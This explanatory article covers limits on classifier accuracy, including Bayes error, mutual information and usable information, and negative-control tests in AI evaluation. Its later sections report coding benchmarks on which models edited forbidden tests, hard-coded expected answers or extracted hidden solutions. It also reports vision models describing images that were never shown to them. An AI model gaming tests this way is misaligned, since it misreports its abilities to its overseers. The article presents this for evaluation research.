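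Wheat and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour, divergence and density-based estimators on artificial data with known Bayes errors. Their four scenarios ranged from two simple clusters to a bull's-eye pattern, in which one group formed the centre and outer ring and the other formed the ring between them. They ran more than 2,500 simulations for each combination of scenario, sample size and number of measurements per case. They wanted the middle 95% of an estimator's errors to span less than 5 percentage points.

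Nearest-neighbour methods were the most accurate overall. To meet the target in every scenario, they needed 1,000 cases per group with two measurements per case, 2,000 with three and 2,500 with four. By comparison, a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 measurements. With ten measurements per case, a standard density-based method was typically wrong by almost 30 points, mostly because its estimates were too low.

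The estimated lower bounds were often higher than the true Bayes error. With 20 measurements and 1,000 cases per group, the Henze–Penrose lower bound was sometimes more than 6 percentage points too high. In the bull's-eye scenario, with 12 measurements and 500 cases per group, the nearest-neighbour lower bound could be almost 13 points too high. An evaluator who trusted either bound could have wrongly declared a real result impossible.

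### What no estimator can guarantee

Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999) proved in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation* that no method of estimating the Bayes error converges at a guaranteed rate for every distribution, even if the input is a single whole number. Some methods eventually approach the right answer, but without further assumptions, nobody can say how many cases are enough.

To see why, suppose the input is an identification number drawn at random from a list of ten billion. In the first scenario, a fair coin toss fixes each number's label in advance, so the number determines the label and the Bayes error is zero. In the second, a new coin toss decides the label every time a number comes up, so the Bayes error is 50%. An evaluator with 10,000 cases has only about a 0.5% chance of seeing any number twice. Without a repeat, the evaluator can't tell the two scenarios apart. A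 method with at most a 5% chance of overstating the Bayes error must therefore report zero almost as often in the second scenario as in the first.

The negative results don't rule out estimates that rest on assumptions. In *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error*, Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues (2003) found the same obstacle when predicting a quantity instead of a label, then studied two estimators that work if similar inputs have similar average outcomes. This assumption is reasonable for a blood measurement but hard to defend for raw images, because two photographs can have almost identical pixels and still differ in the detail that matters.

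McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved a similar negative result for mutual information in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. It applies to any method that gives a lower bound on mutual information with 99% confidence for every distribution. With N cases, where N is at least 50, that bound will almost always be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats. For 10,000 cases, this is about 23 nats, or 34 bits. The reason is again that a sample without repeats can't distinguish an enormous set of possibilities from one with only a few times N² members. They also found an error in the proof behind MINE, a popular neural-network estimator whose inventors had claimed that a modest number of samples was enough.

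This theorem limits attempts to prove that an input carries a lot of information, such as hundreds of bits about a picture that someone is looking at. It hardly matters for choosing among 1,000 labels, which takes only about 10 bits. To refute a claim with Fano's inequality, an evaluator needs an upper bound on the information. The two worlds show that an upper bound is no easier to prove, because the identification number carries one bit about the label in the first world and none in the second.

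### Estimates that can support a refutation

An evaluator can avoid the two-worlds problem by knowing how the input is generated, or by seeing the same input or the same case more than once.

The limit is easiest to estimate when the measurement noise is known. Suppose a developer claims to distinguish two solutions, whose concentrations differ by one unit, from a single reading. Repeated readings of reference samples show that the instrument's errors are normal, with a standard deviation of one unit. The separation is then 1, and no analysis of one reading can be right more than 69% of the time on an even mix of the two solutions. The evaluator can calculate this limit without labelled cases, but it depends on the noise estimate. If the standard deviation were half a unit, the limit would be 84%.

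When inputs repeat, the evaluator can count how often the same input appears with different labels. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) applies this reasoning to programs that try to infer a pupil's misconception from a wrong answer in algebra. For a given answer, the error rate is at least 1 minus the probability of the most likely explanation. If two misconceptions produce that answer equally often and 10% of such answers are careless slips, the best guess is right 45% of the time. Asking another question can raise this limit on accuracy because the pupil's new answer adds to the input.

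Repeated inputs also make the nearest-neighbour bound valid with limited data, because each case then has an identical partner. Suppose a hospital finds 1,000 separate pairs of patients whose records match in everything the system receives, and the diagnoses differ in 200 pairs. The disagreement rate is 20%, give or take 2.5 points. Using the lower end, 17.5%, the formula gives a Bayes error of at least 9.7% for patients of this kind. If they make up 30% of the population and nothing is known about the others, the Bayes error for the whole population is at least 2.9%.

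The evaluator can also get a second label for each case, using the same process that produced the test labels. If the labels are pathologists' readings of slides, a second pathologist chosen in the same way can read each slide again, and the rate of disagreement goes into the same formula. Two independent labels per case are enough, whereas the soft-label average needs many. The second reader should see at least as much as the system does. If readers see more, they will agree more often than they would from the system's input alone, which only weakens the bound.

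This approach gives no useful limit when the label is a settled fact. A second check of a patient's date of birth or sex will almost always match the first, so the formula gives a Bayes error close to zero, even if a photograph reveals little about either.

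## What a system knows besides the input, and what it can compute

The limits so far apply to an ideal system that receives only the stated input about a case and can carry out any calculation, however long. A real system can score above the limit if it has other information about the case. It can also score far below the limit because its computing power is finite.

### Information that depends on prior knowledge

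Suppose a pharmacist prepares bottles for a drug trial with 1,000 patients. Each patient is equally likely to get the drug or a placebo. To hide this from the doctors, the pharmacist marks each bottle A or B and tosses a coin for each patient to decide which letter means the drug.

| Coin | Contents | Letter on the bottle | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Drug | A | 25% |
| Heads | Placebo | B | 25% |
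| Tails | Drug | B | 25% |
| Tails | Placebo | A | 25% |

A bottle marked A is equally likely to hold either of the two possible contents, so a system that sees only the letter can be right just half the time. The record of coin tosses alone is no more useful, but the letter and the toss together determine the contents.

Let K stand for what a system already knows. The information that an input X gives such a system about the label Y is the conditional mutual information:

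I(X; Y | K) = H(Y | K) − H(Y | X, K)

For the letter, I(X; Y) is 0 bits, but I(X; Y | K) is 1 bit when K is the coin toss. Prior knowledge can also reduce the information an input adds. If K is a copy of a patient's test result, the result adds nothing. The amount of information in the input therefore depends on what the system already knows.

The limit assumes perfect general knowledge, meaning knowledge of how inputs and labels go together in the population. Suppose the pharmacist tosses the coin only once, for the whole trial. Then either A means the drug on every bottle or B does. The limit is 100% because it assumes the system knows which, and a system can find out by opening a single bottle. If the pharmacist instead tosses the coin for each patient, each result is a fact about a single case, and a system that sees only the letters stays at 50% accuracy however many bottles it has opened.

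Training a radiology program on more scans gives it more general knowledge. If it also remembers a patient's previous scan, its input is different, and so is the limit on what it can tell apart. Language models' training data contain both general knowledge and facts about particular cases, which makes the two hard to separate. For example, a model that names the author of an anonymous letter may have recognised the style, or it may have read a signed copy of the letter in a published archive. Contamination, in which the training data include a benchmark's questions or answers, also gives a model knowledge about particular cases.

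One limit holds whatever the system knows. An input can't remove more uncertainty than it has itself:

I(X; Y | K) ≤ H(X)

A single letter, A or B, can therefore never supply more than one bit. Accuracy is limited too. An input with n possible values can raise the chance of a correct guess by at most a factor of n, because the system can give at most n answers, one for each value. If 1,000 people are equally likely to have written a note, given everything the system already knows, one yes/no fact can raise the best chance of naming the author from 0.1% to 0.2%. Ten such facts have 1,024 combinations, which could be enough to identify the author.

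### The falling apple

People have long argued about how much a very intelligent system could learn from a small input. In *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, imagines stars flickering in a pattern that sends Earth one bit per second. After a month and a half, people have about four million bits. Over decades, with the help of later messages, they work out the physics of another universe, whose slow-witted inhabitants are simulating them. In this allegory, the people on Earth stand for an AI and the simulators for its makers. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny fraction of the information his senses gave him.

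Yudkowsky also claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. He allows that it might rank the theory below Newton's, but calls it "still a hypothesis under direct consideration". He adds that the system might guess the theory from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

He accepts the limit and, much as above, says that one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But he argues that the limit is very high. Three uncompressed frames of 640 × 480 pixels contain about 22 million bits, more than enough to write down the known laws of physics.

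titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, replied in 2023 that few of these bits concern gravity. A camera with its lens cap on also produces millions of bits, and they reveal almost nothing about the room.

Measuring an acceleration takes at least three frames, because two give only a speed. At 30 frames a second, a falling apple travels about 1.1 centimetres further between the second and third frames than between the first and second. This rules out a world in which things fall at a constant speed, but titotal lists many other worlds that fit the frames. The camera could be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground could exert a constant force on everything, or the force could depend on an unseen property like electric charge. Explaining the fall by masses attracting each other means assuming an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture. A second apple would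 not help, because the attraction between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is less than three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder.

Telling general relativity from Newton's theory is harder still. Their predictions for the apple's acceleration differ by less than one part in a billion, so over three frames the positions differ by about a hundredth of a nanometre, less than the width of an atom. If each pixel covers 4 millimetres and the system can locate the apple to within a hundredth of a pixel, the separation (d′) between the two theories' predictions is about 0.0000002, and a system that starts with even odds can pick the right theory at most 50.000004% of the time. Even this assumes that the system has exact values for the planet's mass and size, since otherwise a slightly heavier planet would explain the difference.

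Astronomers told the theories apart with better-suited observations. As titotal notes, Mercury's orbit drifts from Newton's prediction by about a hundredth of a degree per century, and the Sun bends passing starlight by less than a thousandth of a degree.

Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he wrote about considering a hypothesis, which doesn't require confirming it. They add that the apple's motion fits general relativity and Newton's theory equally well, so it gives no reason to start with Newton's. To a mind at ease with curved geometry, general relativity might even seem simpler. titotal sees no reason to consider general relativity when simpler physics explains every frame.

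Some of this disagreement comes from mixing up whether a system could list the right hypothesis, rank it highly, or confirm it.

A program can list a hypothesis without any input. If it writes out every possible formula in order of length, it will eventually print the equations of general relativity, even without a webcam. titotal makes the same point with a monkey at a typewriter. The obstacle is computing time, not information, because the number of possible formulas doubles with every added bit of length.

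Ranking depends on both the input and what the system believed beforehand. By Bayes' theorem:

odds after the frames = odds before × (probability of the frames under general relativity ÷ probability under Newton's theory)

The ratio in brackets is almost exactly 1, so the frames leave the order of the two theories unchanged. Suppose a system halves a theory's initial probability for every extra bit needed to write it down. If general relativity takes 100 bits more than Newton's theory, it starts out 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely and remains about that much less likely after the frames. If the system's notation makes general relativity the shorter of the two, it starts out more likely and remains so. An information limit restricts how far an input can change a ranking, but it doesn't determine the initial ranking.

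Confirming a theory requires an input that would probably have looked different if the theory were false. The information limit applies fully to confirmation, so titotal is right that no intelligence could establish general relativity from three frames of an apple, though Yudkowsky didn't claim in his sentence that one could.

It is unclear whether a system that had seen only a few frames of an apple would take general relativity seriously. Einstein's case suggests that prior knowledge matters a great deal. In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky explains that Einstein found his theory by studying the other known laws of physics and asking what further law would fit the same pattern, not by inferring it from watching the planets. Those laws were Einstein's K, and the frames contain very little of it. A reader commenting on *That Alien Message* objected similarly that the people in the story could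 decode the stars only because they had a whole world of experience to draw on.

Another reader argued there that an AI could not work out human psychology from a video of a falling rock, because of "uncorrelation" rather than "information bounds". But a lack of correlation is also an information bound. If the video is equally likely whatever its makers' psychology, the mutual information between the two is zero.

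Ordinary claims can be ambiguous in the same way. A developer may say that a program "identifies" a disease when it only lists several candidates, and a list can include the right answer more often than a single guess can match it. In the earlier example of an X-ray that leaves three diagnoses at 50%, 30% and 20%, naming the two most likely instead of only the first raises the chance of including the right one from 50% to 80%.

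### Pseudorandom numbers

Suppose the pharmacist uses a pseudorandom generator instead of tossing 1,000 coins. The generator is a program that expands a short random seed, here 128 bits, into a long sequence that looks random, here 1,000 bits. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so the generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences that coin tosses can produce.

In principle, it is easy to distinguish the generator's list from a list of real tosses by flagging any list that some seed produces. This rule catches every list from the generator, and the chance that it flags a list of real tosses is at most 2¹²⁸/2¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in 10²⁶². The total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of list is therefore almost exactly 1, and the limit on accuracy is almost exactly 100%.

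The rule requires trying up to 2¹²⁸ seeds, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A computer that tried a billion billion seeds per second would need about ten trillion years. For a well-designed generator, nobody knows an efficient test that does noticeably better than random guessing. Cryptographers rely on the assumption that no such test exists, but nobody has proved it.

The change also affects the trial's secrecy. With real coins, the letters on the bottles carry no information about the contents, but with the generator, the letters on all 1,000 bottles together carry 872 bits, because they narrow the possible lists of contents from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2¹²⁸.

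Suppose a doctor opens 200 bottles. Comparing the contents with the letters reveals 200 of the generator's bits, and almost certainly only one seed fits them. A system with unlimited computing power could find that seed and work out the contents of the other 800 bottles without a mistake. As far as anyone knows, a real system would be right about half the time. A person who had been told the seed could work out the contents in a fraction of a second, because their K includes the seed.

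### Usable information

Mutual information treats all of these systems alike, since it assumes that the observer can carry out any calculation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a version for observers with limited abilities. Let V be the set of rules that an observer can use, where each rule takes an input and gives a probability for every label. The remaining uncertainty, H_V(Y | X), is the lowest average of log₂(1/probability given to the true label) that any rule in V achieves. The usable information is how much the input reduces this uncertainty:

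I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible rule, this equals the mutual information. With a smaller V it can be lower.

Suppose the input is the letter on a bottle together with its coin toss, and V contains only rules that give the letter one score, give the toss another, and convert the total into a probability. No such rule works for every bottle, because the meaning of the letter reverses with the toss. The best one gives every bottle a 50% chance of containing the drug, so the usable information is zero, although the mutual information is 1 bit. If the input is instead a single yes-or-no value, with yes meaning A after heads or B after tails, even a very simple rule can use it. The usable information then rises to 1 bit, and the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

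Encryption is a larger example of this. Xu and colleagues consider a message and its encrypted version under RSA, a widely used encryption method. Anyone with unlimited computing power could calculate either one from the other, so both carry the same mutual information about any label. But the encrypted version has almost no usable information for a person or a language program, and decrypting it creates usable information.

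The data processing inequality applies to a different quantity, although Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of it. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. An observer who can use any rule gains nothing from this, but an observer restricted to V may be unable to do the processing and so gains when someone else does it.

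Usable information also limits accuracy. Suppose two labels are equally common and a system in V is right 95% of the time. If it gives each answer a probability of 95%, the remaining uncertainty is 0.29 bits, so the usable information is at least 0.71 bits, assuming V contains the version of the system that states this probability. Conversely, if the usable information is only 0.2 bits, no such system can be right more than about 76% of the time.

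An evaluator can estimate usable information from a sample if V is not too rich. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of this estimate that shrinks as the number of cases grows. Mutual information has no comparable guarantee, as the example of the identification numbers showed.

However, the resulting limit covers only the systems in V. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example of a V built from one language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A low figure for that model would be weak evidence about a larger one. On a single case the figure can be negative, which means the model would have done better to ignore the input.

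The two corrections can be combined. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a conditional version of usable information, which measures how much an input adds to what is already known, for a given set of rules. Once a doctor has opened 200 of the pharmacist's bottles, the letters on the other 800 have almost no usable information for any known efficient method. If the same method is given the seed beforehand, the letters have 800 bits.

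### How long a limit lasts

No discovery can remove a limit based on mutual information or TV, because it applies to every possible rule. If the limit is based on computational difficulty, it applies only to known methods and lasts until someone finds a better one.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that this had happened to some of the cryptography that protects the internet. While testing unreleased AI models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses that "are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed". The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. They are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. They say the US standards for it rely on different mathematics that doesn't have these weaknesses.

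Messages sent under the affected systems contain the same information as before, but the methods for extracting it have changed, so messages that an eavesdropper stored years ago may become readable. Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so outsiders can't tell from the statement which limits changed or by how much. The new standards also depend on computational difficulty, so a better algorithm could weaken them too.

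Anthropic had published earlier results in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much stronger attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* adds that the simplified cipher was AES-128 with seven rounds of scrambling; the full version has ten. Neither attack affects systems in use.

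The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that an attack like the one on HAWK is easy to check because anyone can run the code on a weakened version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. A faster attack that would still take far too long to run, like the one on AES, is harder to check. A computer-verified proof can help, but experts still have to confirm that the proved theorem is the intended one.

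An evaluator can use the same kind of check on a system that seems to beat a computational limit. If a developer claims that a program can read encrypted messages, the evaluator can toss a coin 40 times, encrypt each result with a fresh key and have the program identify the results. The chance of guessing all 40 correctly is about one in a trillion. If the program succeeds without access to the keys, the supposed limit was wrong.

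Willison (2026) quotes Green, who calls this a very good time for AI to become skilled at breaking codes, because the world is already replacing its old ones. Green makes an exception for the case where AI undermines "all of our hard problems altogether". Even then, nobody could tell what is in the pharmacist's bottles from letters assigned by real coin tosses, because those letters carry no information about the contents.

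## Tests in which the right score is known in advance

Estimating a limit takes assumptions about the data, and the estimate can still be too high or too low. A negative control needs no estimate. The evaluator removes the information that a system is supposed to use and repeats the test. A system that uses only that information must then guess, so the evaluator knows the right score in advance. A higher score means that information about the answers reached the system by another route.

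Suppose the evaluator changes every result in the yes/no test to "positive". Half of the people have the condition, so any rule based only on the result will be 50% accurate in the long run. A system that still scores 80% must be using other information, such as the name of the clinic on the form.

### Four ways to remove the information

The simplest control is to blank out part of the system's normal input. The right score is then the best score possible from what remains. If nothing remains, the right score is the share of questions with the most common answer, which can be well above one divided by the number of options. For example, if "C" is correct for 40% of the questions in a five-option test, always answering "C" scores 40%.

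Some systems can't run on a blank input, so the evaluator gives them noise, meaning random numbers in the same format as the real input. The format can itself carry information. If a brain recording contains one block of numbers per word that a person read, noise of the same length still reveals how long the sentence was. A system trained only on real inputs may also fail on noise just because the noise differs from its training data. Training and testing a system on noise shows what score is possible without the signal.

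In a shuffled-label test, the evaluator randomly reassigns the labels among the cases and repeats the whole procedure, including the training. The right score is chance, so a score well above it points to a mistake in the procedure. Suppose a researcher has 5,000 measurements for each of 50 patients, picks the measurements that best match the labels of all 50, and only then divides the patients into a training and a test group. Some measurements will match even shuffled labels by luck, so the test score will be well above chance. But shuffling can't show that a classifier relies on the clinic's name on the form, because it also breaks the link between the clinic and the condition.

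The last kind of control is a task that no honest solution can pass, so the right score is zero and any pass needs an explanation.

A score at the expected level is weaker evidence than a score above it, because it shows only that this system didn't get the answers another way under these conditions.

### Visual questions without the images

Developers use benchmark questions about images to measure how well AI models understand pictures. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave such questions to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro without the images and without saying that they were missing. The six benchmarks covered academic subjects, videos, radiology, microscopy and general medicine. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. On a separate set of 200 questions without images, the models tested on it confidently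 described details of the nonexistent pictures more than 60% of the time on average.

One of the six benchmarks, MicroVQA, has 1,042 five-option questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 456 of them (44%) correctly without the images, compared with 61.5% with them. Chance is about 20% if the correct options are evenly spread, so the question text and what the model had learned in training raised its score well above chance. Some of this help is legitimate, because a description of an experiment or a patient's history narrows down the answers for a human expert too. Memorised questions and patterns in how people or programs write the answer options are less legitimate sources, and removing the images doesn't show how much each source contributed. The models scored higher when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that they had learned something about the benchmark itself.

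Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without the images was larger than the gain from adding them. Their results for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA don't fit this. It answered 335 questions correctly without images, or 32%, and its accuracy with images was 68.8%, a gain of about 37 points.

One test of how much the wording alone could reveal used Qwen-2.5, a small text-only language model with 3 billion parameters. It was trained on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large collection of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with all the images removed. On test questions held out from this training, it beat every leading model it was compared with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen-2.5 came out a year before the benchmark, so its original training is unlikely to have included the test questions. It had apparently learned patterns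 in how the benchmark's makers write questions and answers, which would be useless for a real patient.

The score on a control also depends on how the evaluator asks. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when they left this out. They suggest that the model works differently when it answers as if an image were present. Whatever the reason, the questions were the same, so they contain at least enough usable information to produce the higher score. Benchmark makers who ask a model to guess, and then delete the questions it gets right, will leave in some that a model can answer without the image.

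Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter filter, which deletes every question that at least one of the models being compared answered correctly without the image. This removed 77% of MicroVQA, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4% on the remaining questions. Those figures exaggerate the problem. Three models guessing at random among five options would together answer about 49% of the questions correctly, so the filter would delete nearly half of a perfect benchmark. It also keeps questions whose wording misleads the models, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below chance. Asadi and colleagues warn that the filtered scores are useful only for comparing the models used to do the filtering.

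A model that scores high without the image may still use the image when it has one. A question whose text gives away the answer may also be easy to answer by looking, so GPT-5.1 could have used the image for every correct answer on MicroVQA. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, found direct evidence that some do. They tested seven open models on benchmarks that included yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Without any image, all seven fell to near chance. But accuracy dropped surprisingly little when the researchers blacked out much of the picture or mixed it with heavy noise, perhaps because a rough impression of the scene is often enough.

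Lan and colleagues then tested more directly whether models use the image. They edited pictures to replace the object in the question with an unrelated one, so that the right answer was always "no". Six models still answered "yes" between 27% and 63% of the time. If the edits worked, those answers can't have come from seeing the object, although they may have come from its surroundings.

Neither method shows whether a model used the image for a particular answer. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mirage Probes* that the output alone can't settle this. As a substitute, they marked an answer as suspicious if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and they could often predict this mark from the model's internal activity. They suspect two different causes, answering from the text alone and forming an internal picture of something that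 isn't there, but leave testing this to later work.

### Text decoded from brain signals

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Several research groups have built systems meant to reconstruct a sentence from the EEG of someone reading it. Most of these systems connect a network that processes the recording to a pretrained language model, which can write fluent sentences without any recording.

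Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, tested an influential design by Wang and Ji on recordings of people reading film reviews and Wikipedia sentences. They trained the model on either real EEG or random numbers, then tested each version on both. No test sentence appeared in the training data. The table gives the BLEU-1 score, which is roughly the percentage of words in the output that also occur in the correct sentence.

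| Trained on | Tested on | Score when the system writes unaided | Score when it receives the correct previous words |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 13.7 | 39.3 |
| EEG | Noise | 13.9 | 39.3 |
| Noise | EEG | 14.1 | 39.7 |
| Noise | Noise | 14.2 | 39.7 |

A system that had never received a brain recording did as well as one that had.

The last column uses teacher forcing, in which the system chooses each word after seeing the correct words before it. Developers use this in training, but earlier studies had also used it in testing. The correct words give information about the label that nobody has in real use. Across three language models, teacher forcing raised the score by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5. Without it, the outputs often began with "He was", whatever the person had been reading. For one film review, the system trained and tested on real EEG wrote that a man had been elected to the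 US House of Representatives in 1946.

These results show that the published scores were not evidence of decoding, but EEG may still carry information about what a person reads. With one of the language models, T5, real recordings scored slightly higher than noise (16.6 against 15.5).

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, repeated the noise test with eight models on the same kind of data and also found no reliable difference between EEG and noise. They attribute the failure to the data, because EEG changes from day to day and the older recordings rarely repeat a sentence. In their own benchmark, two participants silently recalled the same sentences 4 or 16 times over several days. They measured the correlation between the system's numerical representation of the recording and a language model's representation of the sentence, rather than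 comparing words. Scores on this measure fell under noise, from 14.9% to 6.0% for Brain-BART, the Wang and Ji design, and from 17.1% to 6.5% for EEGPT, the best model.

The fall shows that the recordings contributed something. But the models had seen the test sentences in training, in other recordings from the same person. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the repetitions with new sentences, Brain-BART's score dropped to 6.0%, about the same as on noise. So the models may only be recognising familiar sentences, which is much easier than translating new ones. The scores on noise are also above zero, so the gap between the two scores is more informative than the score on real EEG alone. The sentence had only a small effect on the signals. Recordings from one person on different days were 18.3% similar when the sentence was the same and 17.7% similar when it was different.

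In *Escaping the BLEU Trap*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also reported a score on the older data that fell when noise replaced real EEG. They measured the percentage of meaningful words in a sentence that a system recovered, ignoring words like "the". An earlier system recovered 2.04% from real EEG and the same from noise. Their own system, SemKey, recovered 2.71% from real EEG and 0.04% from noise.

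That fall is weak evidence that SemKey can read sentences from EEG. SemKey trained on real recordings and was given noise only in the test, where it produced gibberish. Any system that breaks down on unfamiliar input would show a similar drop. The earlier system writes the same sentence for every input, so SemKey's 2.71% should be compared with 2.04%, not 0.04%. A better control would give SemKey a real recording of a different sentence. SemKey's output was closest to the correct sentence among 24 candidates 16% of the time, against 4% by chance, which is stronger evidence. Part of that result could come from telling film reviews apart from Wikipedia text, which SemKey did 84% of the time.

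A drop in score under noise also can't show what kind of information the recording holds. A recording reflects eye movements, tiredness and the time of day as well as language, and similar confounds have undermined studies that classify the images a person is viewing.

### Coding tasks with contradictory tests

In many coding benchmarks, automatic tests check whether a program written by a model works. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests so that they contradict the instructions. The one-off version alters a single expected value, for example requiring 5 from a function that should return 4. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds one that requires a different result for the same input. A program that follows the instructions must fail. The models could read and edit the tests, but the prompt told them to leave the tests unchanged and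 to stop and report any that contradicted the instructions, so the right score was zero.

GPT-5 passed 54% of the conflicting versions of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to repair real software. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, passed 49%. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions of these tasks, but only 2.9% of the one-off versions of 103 shorter programming puzzles.

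Some models edited the tests despite the instruction. Others wrote programs that detected the test and returned the expected answer, or that counted how often the test had called them and changed their answer on the second call. One task required a value to equal two different strings, and GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any string.

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, pass rates fell to nearly zero, so the models had been getting the forbidden answers from the tests. Hiding them also lowered scores on ordinary tasks, where reading the tests is often a legitimate way to learn what a program should do.

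A pass shows that an instruction was broken only if the task is contradictory. To check this for the software tasks, the researchers ran the original human solution and an empty solution against each altered set of tests, and discarded any set that either solution passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They could not do the same for the puzzles, which had no standard solutions.

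The pass rates also depend on the prompt. On the conflicting version of the puzzles, GPT-5 passed 92% with loose instructions and 1% with strict ones. On the software tasks, letting the model hand a faulty task back to a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. So the control measures how a model behaves under particular conditions, not how much of its score on ordinary tasks comes from cheating.

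According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the evaluation organisation METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden solutions. METR's estimate of how long a task the model can complete ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR treats the cheating. *Why do models task game* reports that models that cheat more on such tasks are also more likely to invent answers to impossible questions, such as ones about a command-line tool that doesn't exist.

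### Impossible tasks that nobody intended

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the project's code from before a human fixed it. Hidden tests, mostly written for the human fix, check the model's fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task.

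They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details of the human solution that a correct alternative need not share. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned, and the other 7 had various problems. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the benchmark independently, gives an earlier estimate in *SWE-bench Verified* that 5–10% of tasks contain errors. The 82 tasks alone are 16.4% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and the best score at the time of the audit was already 80.9%.

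One flawed task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The task's tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. A programmer with only the description and the old code could solve the problem in another way and fail. GPT-5.2 passed, and its written reasoning mentioned an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django introduced the parameter in version 4.1 and described it in the release notes. A model might guess the parameter's name, but the version number suggests that GPT-5.2 remembered it.

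GPT-5.2 had therefore used information from outside the stated input. It may not have seen the benchmark's answers, since anyone who follows Django might know the parameter today. But the benchmark is supposed to measure whether a model can repair software from a description, and remembering public release notes would not help with a company's private code.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. This is stronger evidence of memorization if the missing details are hard to guess. Suppose the 31 come from the 82 flawed tasks. A model without inside knowledge that had a 10% chance on each would solve about 8, and its chance of solving 31 or more would be less than one in a billion. If it had a 30% chance on each, its chance of solving 31 or more would be about 8%.

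Some details missing from a task's description can still be guessed. In another task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description. The same line also imports `get_visibility`. If the old code already contained `get_visibility`, a programmer might well have picked the matching name. When OpenAI later audited a different benchmark, it gave its reviewing programs access to the code so that they could distinguish guessable details like this one from details that nobody could work out.

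OpenAI also tested for contamination directly by having GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three could reproduce the human fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's identification number alone. Because GPT-5 could see the answers, another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. The test shows that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but it doesn't measure how many points this added to their scores.

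Prathifkumar (2025) describes a missing-input control that Liang and colleagues ran on the same benchmark. They gave models only the description of the fault, without the code or a list of files, and asked which files contained it. The models were right 60–76% of the time, with o3 scoring highest. This suggests memorisation, but a model could score above zero without it, since a description often names the faulty part of the program and many programmers know how Django organises its files.

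Answers can reach a model during a test as well as through contamination, so Epoch AI blocks internet access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human fix.

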